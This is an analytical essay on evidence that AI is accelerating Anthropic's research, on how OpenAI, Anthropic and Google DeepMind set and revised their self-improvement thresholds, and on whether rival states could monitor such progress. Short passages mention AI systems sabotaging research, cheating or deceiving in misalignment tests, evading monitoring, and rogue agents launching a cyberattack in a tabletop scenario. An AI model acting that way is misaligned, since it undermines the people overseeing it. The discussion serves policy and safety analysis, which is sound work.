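The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica adds that other ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other laboratories' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

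METR acknowledges that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. If the earlier pace was a fifth below normal, a doubling would be only 1.6 times the normal pace. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it might exaggerate the improvement in tasks that are harder to check.

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. Rodriguez, summarizing the report in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, and would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast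 without AI's help.

The public can't check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

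Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, describes two objections from researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The first is that the public report lacks empirical rigour, largely because of the redactions. The second is that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's finding about training answers only part of the second objection. A company also uses chips to run experiments and research agents, and running more of them could speed up progress without any single training run getting larger.

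In informal Slack polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the estimate from a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. A 12-fold speedup for staff could be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. By Amdahl's law, this would happen if their work had previously taken up about 55 percent of the time and nothing else changed. But after the 2025 trial, there is little reason to take the employees' estimate at face value.

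METR also looked at who was doing the research. Employees said it advanced mainly with help from AI, not through AI working entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. According to McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training alone. If the doubling was real, it therefore happened under human direction, and a red line at intelligence recursion would have permitted all of it.

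METR had raised this possibility months earlier. In May it reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It said the argument overlooked, among other things, the chance that research might accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the argument relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published.

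### How one improvement feeds the next

Future speed depends on how strongly each improvement contributes to the next one. Suppose an advance brings a better model forward by one month. That model does more research and brings its successor forward by a further fraction of a month, *f*. If the same thing happens with every generation, the later gains are *f* × *f*, then *f* × *f* × *f*, and so on. As long as *f* is below 1, they add up to

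total gain = 1 / (1 − *f*) months

One month becomes two if *f* is 0.5, and ten if *f* is 0.9. If *f* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and progress keeps accelerating until chips, data or ideas run short.

A single measurement of pace doesn't reveal *f*. A laboratory working at twice its old speed could be about to level off or could be early in a much steeper climb. Several measurements taken the same way would help distinguish the two, but *f* itself could fall as the easy ideas run out, or rise as AI takes over tasks that had been holding the rest back.

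METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in this conclusion. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also notes that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, which readers would most need to judge whether the extrapolation is reasonable.

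CSET reported that experts disagreed about how fast research automation would proceed and how much it would matter. Some saw an early feedback loop, and others saw the ordinary use of better tools. CSET still called automation a potential source of "major strategic surprise" that justified preparation.

### A smooth rise or jumps

In METR's data, scores for Anthropic's models rose from one model to the next throughout, but the trend line became about twice as steep after October 2025. This suggests that progress sped up without a sudden leap in ability.

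Three models that Anthropic had finished training since July but not released scored on the steeper line, which ruled out a single jump at Claude Mythos with the pace otherwise unchanged. thezvi says that someone who looked only at released models could argue for such a jump. Anthropic's own estimate from shortly before, in the safety report for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7 times, and METR attributes its higher figure to the three newer models.

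The difference between a single jump and a lasting acceleration would matter to a state trying to deter its rival. A single jump might have come from one unusually large model, in which case the old pace would resume. A lasting acceleration would mean the gap between the two countries could grow each month. A government without the unreleased scores would find it hard to tell which had happened.

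It would also be late to learn of a bend in the trend. One or two models above the trend could be flukes, so analysts have to wait for more before they can be confident the slope has changed. Even with a year of data after October 2025, METR's confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. The faster progress is, the more happens while analysts wait. The UK AI Security Institute's November *Technical primer* on research automation, and on the evidence governments need to follow it, warns that such speed-ups could outpace the ability to measure what AI systems can do.

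Some public signs of acceleration have other causes. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looks at the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. This revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's about 10 times, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue increased.

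An industry's combined revenue growth can speed up even if no company accelerates. In an invented example, one company earns 90 and grows 3.5 times a year, while another earns 10 and grows 10 times a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.2 times in the first year and 5.1 times in the second. A deterring state that tracked its rival's whole industry could mistake a change in the companies' relative sizes for an acceleration.

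### What companies could measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of research automation and its effects. They want to track progress and also the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. The last column of this table is based on their account and the company reports described earlier.

| Measure | What it would show | Available to the public |
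|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests of research skill | How well AI replicates papers, writes code or picks ideas to test | Yes, mainly for coding |
| 2. Comparisons with people | How AI alone, people alone and mixed teams do on the same tasks | A few studies |
| 3. Tests of oversight | How often monitoring catches an AI system told to sabotage research | A few related experiments |
| 4. Misalignment tests | Whether AI systems cheat, deceive or sabotage | Yes, in several safety reports |
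| 5. Efficiency | How much less computing power a given score requires each year | Outside estimates |
| 6. Staff surveys | How much faster researchers think AI makes them | Occasional results |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in launching training runs or dividing up computing power | No regular figures |
| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent doing research, directing AI and checking its work | No regular figures |
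| 9. Defects | How often AI's work proves faulty under different levels of review | No regular figures |
| 10. Subversion | Attempts by AI systems to undermine real research | No regular count |
| 11. Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Partly, from sites such as LinkedIn |
| 12. Use of computing power | Shares going to training, experiments and running AI internally | Outside estimates |
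| 13. Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | No regular figures |
| 14. Permissions | What AI systems may do without human approval | No regular list |

Companies publish much more about what their models can do in tests than about what they let the models decide, which is closer to the red line. Measures 7 and 14 would help most here. A laboratory near full automation would use AI to choose its training runs, and few entries on its permission list would still require a person. A change to that list also has a specific date, unlike a change in research speed.

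Neither measure is easy to obtain. Chan and colleagues rate information about high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive, because it would probably reveal a company's strategy. Researchers might also play down AI's part in a decision to protect their reputations. For that measure and three others, including the use of computing power, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals. These reports might help the US or British government, but a rival government would still have to steal the figures or negotiate for them.

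These measures would fill some of the gaps in reporting that Sarma and colleagues identified. Several would help show how far companies have automated research, and the twelfth would help show how much computing power AI directs. None directly counts improvements that began as AI's ideas. The survey about high-stakes decisions comes closest, since it could include a question about whether AI supplied the options people chose from.

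Some of the measures that outsiders can estimate, such as a laboratory's headcount, are easy to misread. Chan and colleagues think headcount could stay high or even rise until shortly before full automation, because people become more valuable while they are the only ones who can do the remaining tasks. A laboratory could therefore be hiring rapidly at a late stage of automation, when a spy might expect its staff to shrink.

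Efficiency gains are similarly hard to attribute. A company might need less computing power for the same score because AI improved its methods, because people did, or because it now trains larger models and some methods work better at larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times more efficient than an older design in small training runs. The same design was 26 times more efficient than the older one in runs that used 30 times as much computing power.

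The paper therefore recommends reading the measures together. If researchers spend fewer hours checking AI's work, the work may have become more reliable or the researchers may have become careless. A rising defect rate would suggest carelessness.

### Whether a rival could see enough

The AI Frontiers commentary doubts that rivals can observe each other well enough for MAIM to work. Its first reason is that chips, computing power and data centres are the most visible signs but may be poor guides to progress, since a new algorithm or a better way of learning from data can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model for considerably less than leading American models cost, and its release in January 2025 surprised senior officials from two American administrations.

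The commentary also argues that monitoring itself is difficult. A breakthrough could come faster than an intelligence service can confirm it, and the work is spread across many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States. Spying to learn how advanced a project is looks much like spying to copy it, so each side has reason to hide more and spread false information about its progress.

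A government could miss a project that should have brought a response (a false negative) or attack a harmless one (a false positive), and either mistake could be disastrous. The United States might make the second mistake if China stockpiled chips for a new national cloud service and the United States took the stockpile as a sign of imminent superintelligence. False alarms can outnumber correct ones even when intelligence is good. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has begun an intelligence recursion, and that an intelligence service would detect a real one 80 percent of the time and raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there is none. If the service raises an alarm, the chance that the recursion is real is only about 30 percent.

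MAIM's supporters reply that large data centres are hard to hide and that spies can learn the rest, since security at most AI laboratories is lax. The AI Frontiers commentary agrees about security in the West, but expects Chinese laboratories to be much harder to penetrate. If so, China could watch American companies more closely than the United States could watch Chinese ones, and the United States would be basing its threat on poorer information. Many Chinese companies release their models openly, which partly makes up for this gap, although a released model reveals little about how the company produced it.

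METR's findings weaken the argument from physical signs. If training compute did not grow faster than before, a rival tracking only the size of training runs would have seen no change in the trend while the pace of improvement doubled. Monitoring data centres might have revealed more if Anthropic was also giving many more chips to experiments and research agents, but satellite images don't show how a company divides its chips between research and customers.

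Espionage might reveal more than outside measurements do. The most important public evidence in METR's report came from a set of test scores, including those of three unreleased models, and a record like that would be small enough to steal. A spy could also read what Anthropic removed from the public version. The public and private versions can also differ in wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast, while a private version of the same report described it as plausible that AI had already done so.

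Stolen figures would still be hard to interpret. METR's staff could ask Anthropic's researchers what the numbers meant, but both groups remained uncertain. Close observers without that access had also misjudged the pace. thezvi points out that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

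AI research agents may make the spying easier and more dangerous. Sarma and colleagues warn that these agents have the same access as trusted employees to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, and that someone who compromised one could subtly influence the systems it helps to build. A spy who controlled an agent could therefore both watch the research and sabotage it. A company that discovered the intrusion would have trouble telling whether the spy had intended sabotage, and its government might assume so.

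Whether people still direct the research is a simpler question, and spies could probably answer it more reliably. METR learned this largely by talking to employees, and spies might learn as much from a few months of stolen messages. The answer would have been yes in both October 2025 and October 2026, though METR estimates that the laboratory was improving its models twice as fast by the later date.

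## Company thresholds for AI self-improvement and how they were applied

The leading AI companies have already set their own thresholds for automated research. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, they agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites a METR count in which 9 of 12 company safety policies had capability thresholds and 8 had conditions for halting development.

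These policies are promises by individual companies, not threats between states. Each company chooses the precautions it will take if it crosses its own threshold, and it can rewrite the policy. Foreign governments have no say in either decision. But nobody has written more detailed triggers for research automation, and the companies have had to apply them to real models.

| Company and level | Condition | Baseline | What crossing requires |
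|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | The model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Strong security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | "A superhuman research-scientist agent", or new model generations in a fifth of the time for several months | Progress in 2024 | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
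| Anthropic (April 2026) | AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | The pace expected without significant help from AI | No automatic halt |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Use of the model makes AI progress "substantially" faster | "Historical rates" | A higher level of security |

Only OpenAI's Critical level refers to full automation, which is where MAIM's supporters would put the red line. Yet neither of OpenAI's two tests depends on whether people still direct the research. A laboratory that handed all its research to agents only as good as its staff, and worked just three times faster because it was short of chips, would have begun an intelligence recursion without meeting either test.

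### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's first policy, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), covered self-improvement under "Model Autonomy", along with a model's ability to survive and copy itself outside the company. A model reached the High level if it could do open-ended machine-learning work in a production codebase that amounted to a significant step towards self-improvement. Fully autonomous AI research was one way to reach Critical. OpenAI could not release a model that was still at High with safeguards in place.

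The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes self-improvement a separate category, on the grounds that a rapid acceleration could be hard to track and cause severe harm in unpredictable ways. It now lists survival and replication as a subject for further research. At the High threshold, it now specifically requires security against theft and tampering, but specifies no limit on using the model for research.

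The agents that now write most of the laboratories' code would very probably reach High under the 2023 wording. The 2025 wording is harder to apply. OpenAI's "research intern" sounds close to a mid-career assistant, but people had to help it at least once in more than half of the half-day tasks it completed, so it may not be "highly performant" in OpenAI's sense. AI Lab Watch judged in its review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that the new High level was not too high, because models below it aren't frightening in terms of self-improvement.

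The fixed baseline helps guard against salami tactics. OpenAI has to measure how much each model helps its researchers against how they worked in 2024, so small improvements add up across models. If it compared each model only with the previous one, every step might look minor.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and how to respond. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without it. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

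OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change and judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's. Even with these conditions, OpenAI's promise depends partly on its competitors' behaviour.

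### Thirty months of progress before the trigger

OpenAI's speed test gives the example of a model generation shortened to four weeks, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. The faster pace must be sustainable "for several months", a period OpenAI doesn't define.

If it means six months, a laboratory will make 5 × 6 = 30 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before meeting the test. That is about six and a half model generations. Normal progress accounts for six of the 30 months, so the laboratory would be two years ahead of the old trend.

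A LessWrong post of May 2026, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, makes this argument but puts the figure at roughly three years. It assumes that the pace jumps straight to five times normal and stays there for six months, which gives two and a half years. The post rightly calls this assumption charitable to OpenAI. If the pace instead climbed evenly to five times normal over a year, that year would bring 36 months' worth of progress. The six months that followed would add another 30, for a total of 66 months' worth by the time the laboratory met the test.

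The post contrasts OpenAI's multiple of five with Anthropic's multiple of two. Anterola and colleagues show that the two can be equivalent if "several months" means three and both companies start from the same baseline:

| Pace and duration | Progress, in months at the old pace | Lead over the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast for 12 months | 24 | 12 months |
| Five times as fast for 3 months | 15 | 12 months |
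| Five times as fast for 6 months | 30 | 24 months |

This equivalence depends on a sudden jump in pace. Suppose instead that the pace rises smoothly and doubles every year. After about 18 months, the laboratory will have completed a year with twice the normal progress and made 2.6 years' worth of progress in total. It will complete six months at no less than five times the old pace only in month 34, when the total will be 8.8 years' worth. So if automation is gradual, as the salami objection assumes, OpenAI's test is met much later than Anthropic's.

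One reason to require a sustained speed-up is that a single unusually good model could be a fluke. A test that used a lower multiple or a shorter period would catch acceleration earlier but raise more false alarms.

OpenAI's other test, the superhuman research agent, was supposed to give earlier warning. The LessWrong post objects that AI would meet this test only once it was better at research than the best people. It also criticizes OpenAI for giving no benchmark for "superhuman" and no way to tell whether two model generations represent equal progress.

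The post adds that Epoch AI's estimate for the efficiency of training algorithms, one of the best-measured trends, has a confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, and suggests that measurement error might therefore hide a fivefold acceleration. This probably overstates the difficulty, since researchers who used the same method before and after a change would make many of the same errors both times. The missing definitions are a more serious problem, because OpenAI could choose them after seeing the results.

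The post's main demand is for outside judges. In GPT-5.5's system card, the safety report that accompanied the model, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluator. US government testers and outside specialists examined the model's biological and cyber capabilities, and British government testers also examined its cyber capabilities.

OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly. One commenter wanted development to stop immediately, arguing that each new model makes a pause harder. Someone replied that a future red line is more politically acceptable than one that applies today. That may well be true, and it would also help explain why companies tend to set their thresholds some way beyond current practice.

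In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. But thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that their access falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. The initial assessments cover alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and the safeguards around the models. They may help OpenAI decide whether a model is safe to use for research, but they don't establish how much that research has accelerated.

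### Google DeepMind's changing wording

Google DeepMind has made its threshold less precise over time. In May 2024, its example was a model that could triple the pace of progress in algorithms. The February 2025 version mentioned doubling the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress. The September 2025 version, which Anterola and colleagues quote, refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and doesn't specify a multiple or a reference period.

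Above the acceleration level, Google has a separate level for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. Google's own review bodies decide whether a model has reached either level, and reaching one calls for tighter security around the model. Since 2025 Google has also said it would review the safety case for large-scale internal use of such a model.

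The acceleration level applies to a model that "has been used" to speed up AI development, so a model reaches it only after the speedup has happened. Anterola and colleagues regard the level as compatible with their proposed fivefold threshold because Google never defines "substantially", but it is equally compatible with a twofold threshold.

DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon shows how much this leaves to judgment. It describes a statistically uncertain 30 percent rise in the pace of improvement since April 2026, which few people would call "substantial".

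A historical baseline still needs a date if it is to catch gradual change. If AI had already raised the pace of progress to 1.5 times its 2024 level by the spring of 2026, a further 30 percent rise would bring it to 1.95 times the 2024 level. A comparison with the period just before April would show only the 30 percent.

### Anthropic's move from a junior researcher to a doubling

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had two thresholds for AI research. The lower was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The higher was a dramatic acceleration, defined as two years of progress at the average 2018–2024 pace in one year.

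If a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic was required to have strong security and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The higher threshold required security meant to withstand theft by foreign governments. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer made the decision.

Anthropic at first relied largely on automated tests to show that its models were below the lower threshold. By November 2025 this was becoming harder, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the company also surveyed 18 employees, most of whom were among the company's heaviest users of Claude's programming tool. None thought the model had crossed the threshold, although two described it, with reservations, as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher. The median respondent reported being twice as productive.

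The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out in February 2026 and did so well on most of the automated tests that those tests could no longer rule out that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic now relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that three months of work on the software around the model could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. The survey is weak evidence for such a decision, especially since programmers in METR's 2025 trial had badly misjudged how AI affected their own speed.

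Later that month, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the entry-level researcher test for automated research but kept the doubling test. It also withdrew Anthropic's promise to pause development whenever the company lacked adequate safeguards. Since then, Anthropic has mainly used published risk reports to explain why it considers its models acceptably safe.

Version 3.2, from April 2026, changed the baseline as well. Anthropic now asks whether AI progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, is substantially responsible. Anthropic says that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double progress.

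Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's example of a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain. Earlier versions of the policy put the average gain between 2018 and 2024 at about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one would have meant a gain of more than a thousandfold. If Anthropic expects ninefold gains without AI's help, the new threshold is easier to reach than the old one.

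### From staff surveys to the slope of a curve

Anthropic changed its test when the threshold changed. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, it checked whether its models' scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising faster than before. This test addresses the threshold more directly than a survey does, but its result depends on which models the analyst compares.

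Anterola and colleagues used these scores to check Mythos against their own proposed threshold, a pace five times the old trend for at least three months. Mythos scored 161, compared with 145 for Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, a rise equivalent to 43.6 points a year. Scores had risen by 16.4 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the new pace was about 2.7 times the old one.

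This is more than double the old pace, but well short of five times. At the old pace, the score would have risen by about 6 points in 134 days, but it rose by 16. A full year at double the old pace would add 16.4 extra points, and Mythos's score was already 10 points above the old trend. By this measure, Mythos had brought Anthropic about three-fifths of the way to a year-long doubling in less than five months.

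A slope drawn between two models is unreliable, though. Measuring from Opus 4.6 instead gives a ratio of 3.3, but over only 61 days. METR later had a full year of models and put the ratio at 1.9. Anterola and colleagues also had to read some of the scores off a chart.

They point out two further weaknesses. The test is backward-looking, since Mythos could not have contributed to research done before it existed. If Mythos makes Anthropic's researchers faster, the effect will appear in later models. A company could also stay under the limit by delaying a release, because outsiders usually know only when a model came out, not when it was ready.

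Anthropic's public reports in August 2026 and for Haiku 5.5 put the speedup at less than twofold, but METR then estimated that the pace had roughly doubled.

It is unclear from METR's estimate whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast as before and attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Without AI's help, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI has therefore sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2), which is below the doubling that Anthropic's current wording requires. With the same 80 percent share, progress would have to be almost 2.7 times as fast as before to meet the threshold, which is within METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

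A laboratory could thus be working at twice its earlier pace and still be below a threshold described as a doubling, because the threshold is supposed to measure only AI's contribution. But a foreign government worried about losing its position would care about the full increase, whatever caused it, and would find it even harder than METR to work out AI's share.

The policy also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed. If Anthropic's leaders expect the acceleration to continue, they may have to treat the threshold as crossed before scores confirm it. This is a forecast, so two honest reviewers could easily disagree.

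### What happened when a model reached Critical

OpenAI has not announced that any model has reached Critical for self-improvement. In September 2026 it wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. But one model has reached Critical for cybersecurity. For both categories, the policy requires OpenAI to halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards.

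The 2025 framework also said OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached a Critical level. In early August 2026, the company announced it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. It was still rewriting the framework later that month, as its models approached or crossed thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

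On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold, and described stronger safeguards for its release. The process took less than a month. In practice, "halt" meant that OpenAI held back some of the work until it had decided what would be safe enough, then went ahead.

OpenAI's precautions were real. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power required. OpenAI also had good reason to write detailed safeguards once it knew what Astra could do. But a company that has just built a valuable model is under pressure to find a standard the model can meet, and the same people at OpenAI would decide whether a model had reached the Critical threshold for self-improvement.

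OpenAI does not appear to have published the finished rewrite by the start of December, though it has published parts of a new approach. In September it issued early guidelines for "safety cases", structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. By November it required a safety review at each stage from training to release, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

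On 30 November OpenAI proposed something closer to an industry-wide red line. *People must remain in control of the future* calls for developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. To pass the first one, a developer would have to show that people can reliably monitor its models.

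Perplexity is easier to measure than a speed-up, and OpenAI has published its own figures over time. But perplexity describes how capable a model is, not how much of a laboratory's research the model does. Two companies with equally capable models could have automated very different shares of their work. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what level of its published automation figures would trigger limits, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*.

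### Moved or corrected

These revisions could mean that the companies moved their thresholds to avoid crossing them. The timing at Anthropic looks suspicious, since it stopped using the entry-level researcher as its test in the same month that it reported having no automated test left to rule that level out. It also began explicitly distinguishing productivity from progress soon after a staff survey in which the median respondent claimed to produce four times as much with AI. Google DeepMind dropped its numerical example as AI took over more of its programming, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework while Astra approached a Critical level.

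The companies may also have learned that their early thresholds measured the wrong thing. Replacing a junior researcher is a poor proxy for danger, because a laboratory could automate all its junior work and still wait weeks for training runs. For the same reason, Anthropic is right to distinguish productivity from progress. Precise thresholds also have drawbacks. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one warned that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the risk of an intelligence explosion.

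The direction of the changes can help distinguish these explanations. A company that only wanted to avoid its thresholds would always make them harder to cross, whereas honest corrections should sometimes make them easier to cross. The evidence from the definitions is mixed. Anthropic's ninefold example seems to lower its threshold, but its counterfactual baseline can raise it. OpenAI's 2025 version gave self-improvement a fixed baseline, but also introduced a speed test at the Critical level that would be met very late. Anthropic let METR examine its data and publish a higher estimate of acceleration than Anthropic's own, which is hard to explain if the company only wanted to stay below its threshold.

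Companies have mostly weakened the consequences they promised. OpenAI no longer has a specific rule against releasing a model that reaches High for self-improvement, and Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Competition is a more likely reason than better measurement, which doesn't explain either change. A company has more to lose by stopping when its rivals are close behind. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that voluntary policies like these may need to become widely mandated standards, according to Kumari in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*.

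A deterring state could not safely base the trigger for its threat on one of these documents, because the developing state's companies could change the definition in the next version, for good reasons or bad ones. The deterring state would then have to either keep the old wording, and risk acting over a test that even independent experts now consider mistaken, or accept the new wording and let the companies it hopes to restrain decide where the line is.

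## What prompted a response in 2026

If the salami objection is right, people should react less strongly to a gradual change than to a sudden one with the same result. Psychologists tested this prediction on individuals long before anyone applied it to AI. In 2026, AI companies interrupted some of their own work, which provided a cruder test.

### Coins in a jar

The best-known experiment has lost the support of one of its two authors. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked 76 people to check estimates of the money in a jar of pennies. In each of 16 rounds, a checker saw a photograph of the jar with an estimate below it, then either rejected the estimate or signed a statement that it was within 10 percent of the true amount.

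The jar always held about $10. Half of the checkers saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to $14. The others saw the estimate climb by about 40 cents a round until it reached $14 in the same round. For the last six rounds, both groups saw the same figures.

Checkers earned 4 percent of any estimate they approved, or 56 cents for a $14 estimate. One time in ten, the computer verified the estimate and fined them $5 if it was too far off, so a false approval cost them 50 cents on average. They therefore had only a slight financial reason to approve, and the incentive was the same in both groups. Yet the gradual group approved 52 percent of the $14 estimates, compared with 24 percent in the abrupt group.

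The 10 percent limit was exact, but the checkers couldn't count the coins, so they had to judge by eye whether an estimate had crossed it. In the gradual group, the estimates passed the limit in the fourth round, seven rounds before the other group saw anything wrong. The sudden jump also had less effect when it was repeated. Only 3 percent of the abrupt group approved the first $14 estimate, but 37 percent approved the sixth.

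In a second experiment, 74 people checked estimates for 12 rounds and then made their own. The gradual group valued the jar at $11.14 on average and the abrupt group at $10.23. This suggested that slow inflation had changed people's own judgment of the jar's value as well as which estimates they would approve.

None of this is safe to rely on. In February 2025 Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators describe the origins of their data, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. The replication did not confirm the original result, and he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He also wrote that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies and that he never had the raw data. According to *The Fraudulent Science of Success*, an article in The Atlantic, a Harvard Business School investigation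 concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, but she denies doing so.

Some of the published numbers are also odd. A statistical test in the second experiment lists 200 observations, but 74 people judging two rounds each would produce 148. In the first experiment, 26 percent of the gradual group approved the first $14 estimate, and 61 percent approved the next, nearly identical one. An unusual photograph might explain that difference, but slow habituation doesn't.

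Professional auditors are a better comparison for intelligence analysts than students looking at coins. Rose, Rose and colleagues (2021), in *Why financial executives do bad things*, had auditors evaluate executives' decisions. The auditors saw a higher risk of fraud when the chief financial officer set a bad tone, but they did not react to the slippery-slope condition. Their lack of reaction doesn't support the idea that gradual change lulls trained observers, but it doesn't suggest that they are especially alert to it either.

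The salami objection still holds despite the failed replication, because it doesn't depend on anyone being lulled. In Maass's model, the defending state can notice every slice and still let each one pass, because retaliating would harm it more than losing the slice. A government can guard against inattention by keeping records and comparing new systems with old ones, but this does not reduce the harm it would suffer from attacking a data centre.

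### Exercises about AI rivalry

Strategists also study these choices in tabletop exercises, where people play governments or companies in an invented crisis. In the games described in the MIRI essay, American and Chinese teams slowed each other's projects through sabotage but didn't stop them. Abecassis doesn't say what set off the sabotage, so his account shows that players will respond to a rival's project, but not whether they were responding to a breakthrough or a slowly growing lead.

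Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) hints at what prompted a response. The game's developers found that when governments in the game saw themselves falling behind, they sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The developers said this concern had been rising over time.

A country falls behind gradually, so this counts somewhat against the salami objection. But the players were trying to prevent a deployment, which is a single event near the end of the process. A game that fits years of development into a few hours also turns many small steps into a few large ones, which players may find easier to respond to.

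RAND has run more of these exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of a scenario in which participants advised the US president. They first received intelligence that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company announced that it had passed a performance threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for government support.

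Both pieces of news came suddenly, but neither produced an automatic response. Participants had to decide whether the technical claims were true, what AGI meant and how much time they had. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Others cared more about safety and were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

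RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a scenario in which rogue AI agents launch a worldwide cyberattack. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the agents themselves. A sudden event can force officials to discuss a response, but they may still disagree about which one to choose and whom to direct it at.

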